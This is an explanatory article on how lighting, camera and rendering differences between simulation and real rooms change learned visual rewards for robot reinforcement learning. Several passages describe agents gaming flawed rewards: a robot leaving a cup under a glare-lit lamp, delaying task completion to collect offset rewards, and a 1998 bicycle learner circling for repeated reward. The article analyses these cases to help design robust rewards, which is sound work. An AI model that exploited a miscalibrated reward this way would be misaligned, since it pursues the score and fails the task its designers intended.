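# How changes in appearance between simulation and real cameras affect learned visual rewards

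## What is a visual reward model, and where does appearance enter the reward?

A visual reward model is a trained network that turns camera images, often with a written task description, into a number. A robot or simulated agent learns to maximize that number as its reward. Because the number depends on the image, it can change when someone switches on a lamp or swaps the camera, even if the robot's behavior stays the same.

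The robot learns by reinforcement learning. At each step the world is in some state $s$ (where the arm is, where the cup is, whether the gripper is closed), the robot takes an action, the state changes, and the robot receives a reward. The robot chooses its actions using a policy, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only the reward defines the task, so if the reward is high for the wrong outcome, the policy gets better at producing that outcome.

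A reward is easy to write in a simulator, because the program stores the coordinates of every object and a few lines of code can return the distance from cup to shelf. A real room has no stored coordinates, so the robot must get its reward from its own sensors, as *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists sensors that earlier projects used: thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and an accelerometer to tell whether a door was open. Each new task needed new instruments. The alternatives are people who label every attempt, or hand-written reward rules, which *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) calls brittle. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026)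 concludes that rewards computed from stored state are practical in simulators and instrumented labs but much less so in open real scenes. Computing the reward from camera images is appealing because most robots already carry a camera.

### Four ways to turn an image into a reward

The simplest way needs no robot data at all. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption end up as nearby vectors, or embeddings. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the closeness of the two vectors as the reward:

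$$r_{\text{CLIP}}(s)=\frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\|\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\|\;\|\mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\|}$$

Here $l$ is a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", $\psi(s)$ is the image of the state $s$, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the sentence's vector and the image's vector, which is 1 when they point the same way. The image encoder encodes the whole picture, including the floor and background, as one vector, so anything that changes that vector's direction can change the reward.

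Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to strip out the irrelevant part. They add a second, neutral sentence ("a humanoid robot") and draw the line $L$ through the two text vectors. With $\mathbf{v}$ for the image vector and $\mathbf{g}$ for the goal vector, both of length 1, the reward becomes

$$1-\tfrac12\left\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{v}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{g}\right\|^2 .$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ recovers the cosine reward. At $\alpha=1$, the reward depends only on the image's position along the line from "robot" to "kneeling robot". These two descriptions define the line, but it may not capture everything relevant, so $\alpha$ still has to be tuned. A change in lighting may also shift an image's position along the line.

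A second family of models learns from videos of robots at work. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives every frame a progress score from 0 to 1. It was trained on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. For an expert demonstration of $T$ frames, the correct score for frame $t$ is $t/T$. Failed attempts have no such label, so the model also receives pairs of videos and learns to pick the one that does the task better. In some pairs, the worse video is an expert clip with a section played backwards, which teaches the model that progress can be undone.

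Labels of the form $t/T$ measure elapsed time, so a network can fit them with any visual cue that advances with time. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, ran 27 evaluators on 1,117 real-robot videos and found that frame-by-frame scores followed the course of the execution more closely than the actual state of the task. Some progress models get their labels from other sources. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) train a small network to rank states as a simulator's own reward does, using two camera images and a text goal.

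Success detectors judge only whether the task is done. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) poses this as a question about a video to Flamingo, a vision-language model fine-tuned on clips that human raters had marked as success or failure. A recent open example, *RoboJev* (2026), also learns from one success-or-failure label per trajectory and keeps the pretrained image encoder frozen. Freezing the encoder saves compute, but it means that training the detector can't change how the encoder represents shadows and colour casts. Singh and colleagues turn a detector into a reward by taking the logarithm of its success probability. This reward often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, so it gives some guidance before the task is done.

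In the last family there is no question about the task at all. VIPER, which Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, trains a video model on recordings of expert behaviour and then rewards the agent for producing video that the model finds likely:

$$r_t=\ln p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})$$

where $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$. In practice the model conditions on a short window of recent frames, and the agent gets a bonus for exploring. The model breaks each frame into a grid of codes and predicts them one by one, so every patch of the picture adds its own term to the reward, whether or not the patch has to do with the task. Escontrela and colleagues ran into this with the video game Pong. In their expert recordings the opponent's score was always zero. Once the opponent won a point during training, the scoreboard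 showed a digit the model had never met there, and the agent tended to behave erratically. Masking the scoreboard made the learned policies more stable. (The score is part of the game's state, so this is not a pure case of changed appearance, but the mechanism is the same.)

These four families differ in how they compute the reward. The survey by Liang and colleagues instead groups 114 methods by what the reward measures, so its categories don't correspond to these families. It classes the CLIP reward as an estimate of absolute progress and *Robometer* as a hybrid, because that model outputs progress, success and a preference together.

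### The observation map

All four kinds of reward take an image as input, though the state itself would be preferable. The observation map, written $\psi$, produces the image from the state. In a simulator, the renderer, the part of the program that draws the scene, determines this map, $\psi_{\text{sim}}$. In a real room, the light, lens and sensor determine $\psi_{\text{real}}$. The robot's reward is $r(\psi(s))$, while the true reward $R(s)$, which a designer with full knowledge of the state would assign, depends only on the state.

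An appearance shift replaces one observation map with another and leaves the state, the dynamics (how actions change the state) and the true reward alone. Its effect on the learned reward is

$$\Delta(s)=r(\psi_{\text{real}}(s))-r(\psi_{\text{sim}}(s)).$$

No part of $\Delta(s)$ reflects the task, because $s$ is the same in both terms. Both maps can come from the same simulator. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example with two cameras in one simulator, where the same execution receives a different reward from the second angle.

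Robotics has a closely related quantity. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the perception gap as the average dissimilarity $D$ between what the simulated and the real sensor would record in the same state:

$$G_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

The observation model $O(\cdot\mid s)$ is a probability distribution over images, because a real camera never returns quite the same picture twice. Rocamonde and colleagues assume a fixed image per state, and their simpler $\psi(s)$ is enough for most purposes as long as $\psi_{\text{real}}$ is understood to have a random part. The size of the perception gap does not determine $\Delta$. A large gap does not affect the reward if the network ignores the features that differ, and a gap too small for a person to notice can still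 change the reward if the network relies on those features. A renderer's realism therefore does not by itself determine whether rewards carry over.

Some changes in $\psi$ also destroy information. For example, a new camera position might hide the inside of a drawer, so that two states, cup inside and cup missing, give the same image. No reward computed from that image alone can be right for both states, however well the model is trained. An overexposed or very dark frame has the same effect. A colour cast usually leaves the evidence in the image, so a network could in principle learn to ignore the cast. When the evidence is hidden, a reward model can at best signal that the image is insufficient, but in the tests of Liang and colleagues no evaluator did so when the decisive view was missing.

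Whether a change in appearance affects the reward also depends on where the reward model runs. If a robot trains entirely in simulation and only the finished policy is moved to the real machine, the reward model is not used on real camera images, so the change can affect only the policy. The reward model receives images with a new $\psi$ when learning continues in the real room, or when someone uses it there to judge or filter the robot's attempts. A reward model trained on real images can have the opposite problem in simulation. CLIP learned mostly from ordinary pictures, so a plain simulated scene is already a shift for it, and Rocamonde and colleagues got better-shaped rewards on one toy task after adding realistic textures.

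### From the scene to the image

The observation map is a chain, and each link can change the picture while the state stays put. It starts with light falling on a surface. For a matte surface, Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *VisionSIM*, a simulator built around realistic sensors, give the intensity that reaches the camera as

$$I=\frac{a}{\pi}\,E,$$

where $a$ is the share of light the material reflects and $E$ is the light arriving at that point. A pixel records only the product. A grey cup in bright light and a white cup in dim light can give the same value, and a shadow, which lowers $E$, can look like a darker material. Coloured lamps do this separately for red, green and blue. Glossy surfaces add reflections, which slide across the object as the camera moves.

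Viewpoint and lens then determine where each point lands in the frame. The usual starting point is an ideal pinhole camera, whose field of view *DiffPhysCam* (2025) gives as $2\tan^{-1}(w/2f)$ for a sensor of width $w$ and a focal length $f$. With a sensor 6 mm wide, a 4 mm lens covers about 74 degrees. A 6 mm lens covers about 53 degrees and makes a cup straight ahead appear 1.5 times as wide. Real lenses also bend straight lines, more so towards the edges. A renderer places the camera exactly where its settings specify, but the camera bracket on the real robot may be a centimetre off.

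Next the sensor collects light for a set time, the exposure. A longer exposure brightens the frame and blurs anything that moves. Pixels that fill up turn plain white and lose their detail. Photons arrive at random, which produces shot noise, and the electronics add read noise. Raising the gain to brighten a dark frame amplifies both. The camera then rounds each value to a whole number and runs further processing, including white balance, which rescales the colour channels so that white objects look white. Many systems also compress the video, which discards fine detail.

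Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of in-camera processing in *SimWeaver*, a project on handling cloth and bags. Their robot carries three cameras of the same model. Even with identical exposure, gain and white balance settings, the difference between the red and green channels in white pixels varied across the cameras by about 39 units on the 0–255 scale. On one camera, the average red value varied by 29 units within five seconds, apparently because the scene and angle changed, and calibration beforehand could not remove this variation. Their simulator was also 7 to 10 percent brighter than the real footage. Three cameras on one robot are a small sample, but they show that replacing a camera with another of the same model can shift appearance.

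Typical renderers leave out much of the process that produces a real camera image. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, fast simulators such as Gazebo Classic and early versions of MuJoCo use an idealised pinhole camera, while newer ones such as NVIDIA's Isaac Sim use ray tracing, which makes shadows and materials much more realistic. Jungerman and colleagues criticise robotics simulators more broadly for typically returning sharp, noise-free images where a real camera might return badly blurred ones.

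| Link in the chain | Real room and camera | Typical fast renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | wear, fine texture, uneven gloss | generic materials, low-resolution models |
| Light and shadow | many sources, light bouncing between surfaces | a few lamps, often no realistic surroundings |
| Reflections | images of the room and of the robot itself | crude or absent without ray tracing |
| Lens | distortion, flare, coloured fringes | ideal pinhole |
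| Exposure | motion blur, clipped highlights, rows recorded at slightly different moments | one sharp instant |
| Sensor noise | varies with light, temperature and motion | none, or random noise of fixed strength |
| In-camera processing | white balance, colour casts, drift | usually none |
| Compression | lost detail, blocky edges | usually none |

*VisionSIM* handles the early and late links separately. It renders a clean scene once, then runs the same frames through different sensor models with adjustable exposure, gain or noise. This changes part of $\psi$ while keeping $s$ exactly fixed.

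Most reward models shrink the image before using it; VIPER's shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking averages away much of the pixel noise but doesn't correct a colour cast or a change in camera position.

### Appearance, physics and task

Moving from a simulator to a real room changes the physics as well as the observation map. Simulators oversimplify contacts, use guessed friction values, and model bodies that bend in reality as rigid. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the dynamics gap and define it separately from the perception gap, as a difference in which state follows from a given state and action. The distinction matters for rewards because a physics error changes the state $s$ itself. Hu and colleagues found that cloth in Isaac Sim was so unstable that the gripper failed to pick up a garment. A reward model that gives such a run a low score is correct, since the garment is still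 on the table. Hu and colleagues dealt with the unstable cloth by using a different physics simulator, and with the colour casts by altering the training images.

Experiments often mix changes in appearance with changes in movement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) tested a relative of VIPER on two sets of simulated tasks. In one, the expert videos show an orange body and the learning agent is grey, so only appearance differs. In the other, the agent has a thicker body than the expert, so it both looks and moves differently. A poor result on the second set could come from either difference.

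New tasks and new objects are another kind of change. Zhang and colleagues note that rewards based on a goal image can be sensitive to viewpoint, object appearance, the robot's body and the scene layout. Viewpoint is part of $\psi$, and an object's surface usually is too. A different robot or a rearranged table is a different state, so it may be correct for the reward to change.

Whether a visual change counts as an appearance shift depends on the instruction. Repainting a red cup blue is an appearance shift if the task is to put the cup on the shelf. But if the task is to fetch the red cup, repainting it changes the true reward, and a reward model that ignored the change would be wrong.

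## Do vision networks rely on surface texture?

Whether a new lamp or camera changes a reward depends on which image features the network uses. A network that recognises a cup by its outline should be less affected by a new glaze than one that recognises it by the glaze. Researchers have studied for years which features image classifiers (networks that name the object in a picture) use. Reward models often reuse encoders from the same line of research, such as CLIP, so the classifier results are a good source of hypotheses about rewards.

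Most early work is on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image and combine the outputs layer by layer. Researchers usually train the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and usually test a CNN called ResNet-50.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Networks that could use only small patches of an image, not their arrangement, still did surprisingly well on ImageNet. This didn't fit the common explanation at the time, which was that CNNs combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects, such as cars. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore made images in which shape and texture indicate different objects.

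They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The source pictures came from 16 everyday categories, and all four networks in the test had classified every source picture correctly. Ten people saw each mixed image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The networks classified the same images. The score, called shape bias, is

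$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither drop out.

People scored 95.9 percent, while ResNet-50 scored 22.1 percent. When ResNet-50 answered either "cat" or "elephant" for the cat with elephant skin, it therefore usually answered "elephant". Among the other networks, VGG-16 scored 17.2 percent, GoogLeNet 31.2 percent and AlexNet 42.9 percent.

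Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the reliance on texture came from the training data. If texture is enough to classify ImageNet photographs, a network can do well in training without learning much else. To make texture useless for predicting the category, they created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81 percent. The stylised images were also much harder to classify from small patches. A network limited to patches 9 pixels wide had the right category among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet images, but the same design trained and tested on the stylised images managed only 10 percent.

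Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether architecture or training was responsible for texture bias. They trained CNNs to classify images with conflicting shape and texture, either by shape or by texture. The networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. One image set showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, which makes the comparison fair because both tasks have the same best possible score.

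The remaining explanation was ImageNet training, especially augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Networks are usually trained on a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 percent of its area. A crop that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on random crops, its shape bias was 19.5 percent, compared with 28.4 percent when they always cropped the centre. Colour distortion, blur and noise also increased shape bias. Combining all three with larger crops and longer training raised it to 62.2 percent without using any paintings, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6 to 71.1 percent.

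Real cameras add colour casts, blur and noise, so the data augmentation used to train a reward model's encoder may matter as much as the encoder's design. Hermann and colleagues found that the network's later layers contained more information about shape than its classifications reflected. A reward model with a new output layer trained on frozen features could therefore use shape even if the original classifier rarely did.

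### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the cue-conflict design. The "texture" that style transfer adds to an object also contains colour and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so the texture category gets more of the image than the shape category does. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also argued more generally that the cue a network follows when cues conflict need not be the one it depends on in an ordinary picture, which seems to me the most important point for rewards.

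Their alternative removes one cue from an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy remains. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the picture to greyscale. They suppressed shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall arrangement (global shape), while a 6×6 grid also breaks up the parts (local shape). Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories, and this time people chose from written names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

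| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy without texture but only 28 percent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that the 2018 result may reflect this dependence rather than a reliance on texture. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and longer schedules, raised the 28 percent to 62 percent. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come from familiarity with similar images, because modern training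 often blanks out parts of images, which resembles the shuffling test.

The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image. ResNet-50 relied much more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, and it relied heavily on colour for several sets of medical images.

A weakness of the method is that the operations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail in place, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 15 to 21 percent of the edge structure. A bigger drop in accuracy might just reflect a more destructive operation. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and compute the ratio $J$ of the spread between categories to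 the spread within them. The damage that an operation $c$ does is then

$$\text{SDI}_c = 1-\frac{J_c}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

which is 0 when the categories remain as easy to tell apart as in the clean images. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy when texture was the target than when shape was. This reverses the 2025 conclusion.

However, Jiang and colleagues also changed the operations. They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, which also softens outlines, and they smoothly warped the image instead of shuffling pieces of it. At the fixed settings they tried before any matching, blur reduced accuracy more than warping did in four of the five CNNs. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64 percent of its accuracy under blur and 72 percent under warping. The new operations may therefore explain much of the reversal, and the matching less of it.

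The blur result is more useful for a robot than the shuffling result because real cameras often blur images but never shuffle them. Losing accuracy under blur is a practical problem even if it is unclear how much of the loss comes from missing texture and how much from softened edges.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the 2018 images and found many of them hard to interpret. People agreed only weakly on which texture an image showed (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.73 for shape). When the networks could answer with any ImageNet category, CNNs on average named the shape in 4 percent of the images and the texture in 21 percent, so the shape bias score is based on a minority of their answers. The score also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of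 textures right has the same score as one that gets 80 and 20 percent.

Kim and colleagues made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures, using categories that people recognise mainly by one or the other, and scored how high each network ranked the right answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 with the old images and 0.49 with the new ones. It therefore showed essentially no preference on the new images, at least for categories chosen to make each cue informative.

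### What newer encoders use

Many current encoders are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and pass information between all of them. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every model they tested from two such families, OpenCLIP (an open counterpart of CLIP) and DINOv2 (which learns from images without labels or captions). On the older cue-conflict images, two of the three OpenCLIP models showed no clear preference. CLIP came closest to the human profile in the suppression tests of Burgert and colleagues. Training with captions may be part of the reason, though CLIP also learned from far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, in experiments on a small-image version of ImageNet, adding language to the training of ordinary classifiers also moved their answers on conflicting images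 from texture towards shape.

"Shape" can mean that the right parts are present or that they are in the right places, and a reward model usually needs to detect the second. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by using an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one arrangement, such as a wolf, and a different object in another, such as an elephant. The local content is identical, so a network can tell the objects apart only by how the patches are arranged. It scores a point only if it names both objects correctly, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

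Across 86 networks, the scores ranged from almost zero to nearly human. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24 percent. A SigLIP model of similar size, trained on images and captions, scored 78 percent, although the two had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but barely raised this score. Doshi and colleagues also found that the score of a DINOv2 model dropped sharply when each patch in the middle layers could draw only on its near neighbours, but changed little when they blocked the neighbours and left the distant patches.

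A vision-language model that answers questions adds a language model to the image encoder, and the language model can change which visual cues affect the answers. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the 2018 images to a range of these models and asked which of 16 options best described each one. Shape bias ranged from 53 to 74 percent, compared with about 60 percent for a CLIP encoder that many of the models contain and 96 percent for people. These figures come from 2023 and 2024 models, which are now several generations old, and from images with the faults that Kim and colleagues found.

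Those faults affect the comparison between models and their own encoders less, because both were tested on the same images. Adding the language model changed shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points. In the three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect, nearly all the probability fell on a single option, even though the encoder's output contained information about both cues.

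Prompt wording also affected shape bias. Prompting the models for texture lowered it, and an automatic search for better prompts widened its range to between 49 and 72 percent, with little change in accuracy. It was easier to move the models towards texture than further towards shape. People's shape bias also fell, from 96 to about 70 percent, when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape. The reward prompts "the cloth is folded" and "the cloth looks smooth" might well direct the same model to different features of the same frame, even if their writer didn't mean to prompt for texture.

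### Does relying on shape make a network robust?

Geirhos and colleagues thought that vision networks rely on surface texture. Their networks trained on stylised images coped better than ordinary networks with noise, changed contrast and most other distortions, none of which had appeared in training. The researchers reasoned that noise and weather easily disturb texture, while an object's shape stays fairly stable. However, the networks trained on stylised images did worse than ordinary ones on blurred images.

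But stylised training both makes texture useless as a cue and exposes the network to a huge variety of appearances. To separate these effects, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained a smaller CNN on several versions of images from 20 ImageNet categories. One version contained only edge maps, black-and-white drawings of the contours, which convey shape with no variety of style. Another blended stylised edge maps with the original photographs, which brings the natural texture back. Every network except the plain baseline had a second stage of training on ordinary photographs.

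| Training images | Answers matching shape, out of 100 conflict images | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0 |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the plain network but was slightly less robust. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the plain one. Variety of style explains these results much better than shape does. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as strong augmentation and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

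They also froze the plain network's filters and retrained only the scale and offset settings of its normalisation layers on blurred images. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43 to 77 percent. The plain network evidently already had features that survive blur but gave them too little weight.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training. Versions with higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs, and shape bias did not predict robustness in general. As expected, higher shape bias was associated with somewhat better recognition of sketches, cartoons and similar renditions, which lack natural texture. The study measured shape bias with the 2018 images, so part of the weak relation could come from a poor measure. A poor measure is a less likely explanation for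 the edge-map result, because Mummadi and colleagues confirmed the increase in shape reliance with a separate test on shuffled patches.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025), a training method emphasising object silhouettes raised both shape bias and accuracy on a benchmark of 17 sets of unfamiliar images. But a new training method can improve many things at once, so this result alone doesn't show that the stronger shape bias caused the gain in accuracy.

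Relying on shape can also hurt performance. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) retrained only the last layer of a CNN for several tasks, using a version whose filters spread over a wider area, which favours shape. It scored 3.1 percentage points higher than the standard version on sketches but 26.5 points lower on dog breeds, which are often distinguished by their coats.

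The evidence therefore favours varying appearance in training over aiming for shape reliance for its own sake. Tests on learned rewards are needed to determine whether this also holds when the network outputs a reward.

### From naming objects to scoring progress

None of these experiments used a reward model. A reward for putting a cup on a shelf has to change as the cup moves, whereas a classifier has to give the same label wherever the cup is. Training on random crops further encourages a network to give the same answer when the cup moves across the frame. An encoder could therefore match people on every test above and still represent position too coarsely to distinguish a cup on the shelf from one held just above it. The puzzle used by Doshi and colleagues comes closest to what a reward needs because it tests the arrangement of parts, but the task is still only to identify which object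 is present.

A reward can also change when classification accuracy does not. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, so its answer stays the same if all the scores fall by the same amount. Suppose dimmer light lowers the match between an image and "a cup on a shelf" from 0.30 to 0.25, and lowers the match with every other sentence equally. The classification is unchanged, but a reward computed directly from the match drops by a sixth. CLIP's 95 percent in the texture test therefore does not rule out large changes in a CLIP reward.

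Some rewards should measure texture, because whether a table is wiped clean, a shirt ironed or a pan greased shows mainly in the surface. A model that ignored surfaces would struggle to distinguish these outcomes, like the shape-oriented network that confused dog breeds. Relying on outlines also does not protect against every change in appearance, since a hard shadow adds an edge that belongs to no object and a new viewpoint changes an object's outline.

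Still, the classifier results suggest that rewards built on older ImageNet CNNs should be more sensitive to blur than rewards built on CLIP or similar transformers. They also suggest that two encoders with equal ImageNet accuracy may differ greatly in how well they capture a scene's layout, and that rewording the task description may change which visual features a vision-language reward depends on. One could test all three predictions by altering the frames of a robot video while keeping the states fixed, and comparing the rewards before and after.

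## Which reward errors change what a robot learns?

If dimmer light lowers a robot's reward by the same amount in every state, the robot's best behavior usually stays the same. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when that action leads to more reward than the alternatives, so an error in the reward matters when it changes how actions compare.

Suppose an appearance shift turns every reward $r$ into $kr+b$, with the same $b$ and the same positive $k$ in all states. If every episode (one attempt at the task) lasts $T$ steps, the robot's total becomes

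$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(kr_t+b)=k\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+b\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t .$$

The last term depends only on $b$, $\gamma$ and $T$, so it is the same whatever the robot does. Multiplying by $k$ scales the differences between policies but doesn't change which policy is best.

The scale $k$ does matter if the robot's objective contains anything besides the visual reward. If the designer also subtracts a collision penalty, halving the visual reward doubles the penalty's relative weight, and the robot may become too cautious to reach the shelf.

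### Early endings and cut-offs

In many robot tasks the episode ends as soon as the task is done, so a constant positive offset in the reward can teach the robot to delay finishing. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and nothing before that, and a change of lighting adds 0.1 to the reward at every step. Ignoring discounting, the robot collects $10\times0.1+1=2$ if it finishes at step 10 and $50\times0.1+1=6$ if it finishes at step 50. Even if it waits 50 steps and never finishes, it collects 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals for finishing at steps 10 and 50 are about 1.9 and 4.6, so the robot still gets more reward by delaying.

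A negative offset instead lowers the total reward with each step, so the robot gains by ending the episode quickly, even through a failure such as knocking the cup off the table, if that also ends the episode.

Fixed cut-offs cause a similar problem. According to *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the published training recipe for *Robometer* subtracts a penalty at each step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the episode once the predicted success probability exceeds 0.6. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the reward model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, because plain yes-or-no answers produced too many false positives. If an appearance shift halved these probabilities and added 0.1, even a probability of 1.0 would become 0.6, which exceeds neither cut-off. The same shift would be harmless to a robot that learned from the raw score in episodes of fixed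 length.

### A cup under a lamp

For example, a robot might have to put a cup on a shelf. Every episode has the same length, and the reward depends on where the cup ends up.

| Final position of the cup | True reward | Halved, plus 0.1 | Same, plus glare under the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shelf | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Near the shelf | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Under a lamp | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose a robot is learning to put a cup on a shelf, using rewards computed from camera images. If a change in appearance halves every reward and adds 0.1, the cup positions keep the same ranking, and the robot still learns to put the cup on the shelf. Now suppose glare also adds 0.5 to the reward, but only when the cup is under a lamp. That position now has the highest reward, so the robot learns to leave the cup there, and longer training makes it do so more reliably.

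Many distortions are harmless in a particular task because they are too small to change which option has the highest reward. If the glare added only 0.1, the reward under the lamp would be 0.3 and the shelf would still be best, even though the change does not have the form $kr+b$.

Keeping the rewards in the right order is not always enough. Suppose a distortion leaves the shelf at 1.0 and the lamp at 0.2 but lowers "near the shelf" from 0.6 to 0.3. The robot can safely set the cup down near the shelf, or it can try a throw that lands on the shelf 40 percent of the time and under the lamp otherwise. The throw is worth $0.4\times1.0+0.6\times0.2=0.52$ on average, which is less than the safe option's true reward of 0.6 but more than its distorted reward of 0.3. So a reward model that ranks every state correctly, which is what Krack and colleagues train for, can still favor a risk the robot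 should not take.

### Rewarding improvement

Ng, Harada and Russell looked for other changes to a reward that never alter the best policy. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), they showed that one can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to each step's reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is potential-based shaping. The robot gains a state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so over an episode almost everything cancels:

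$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Discounting shrinks the first term to zero in a task that continues indefinitely, and the designer can set the final potential to zero in a task that ends. That leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the robot cannot change because it depends only on the starting state. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best.

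Course slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero, or the robot can gain reward by repeating the loop. In a 1998 case, a learner on a simulated bicycle received reward for progress towards a goal and ended up riding in circles to collect it repeatedly.

A visual score can serve as the potential, so that the robot is rewarded for improving the score. If the score is used directly as the reward, the robot is instead rewarded for staying where the score is high. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws this distinction for walking robots. Using the score as the potential removes most of the harm from a constant offset, because adding $b$ to the potential changes each step's reward by only $(\gamma-1)b$, which is −0.001 for an offset of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. It also limits the harm from glare.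 Moving the cup from near the shelf to the lamp gives a reward of about 0.3, and moving it from the lamp to the shelf gives about −0.1, so the detour adds nothing to the total.

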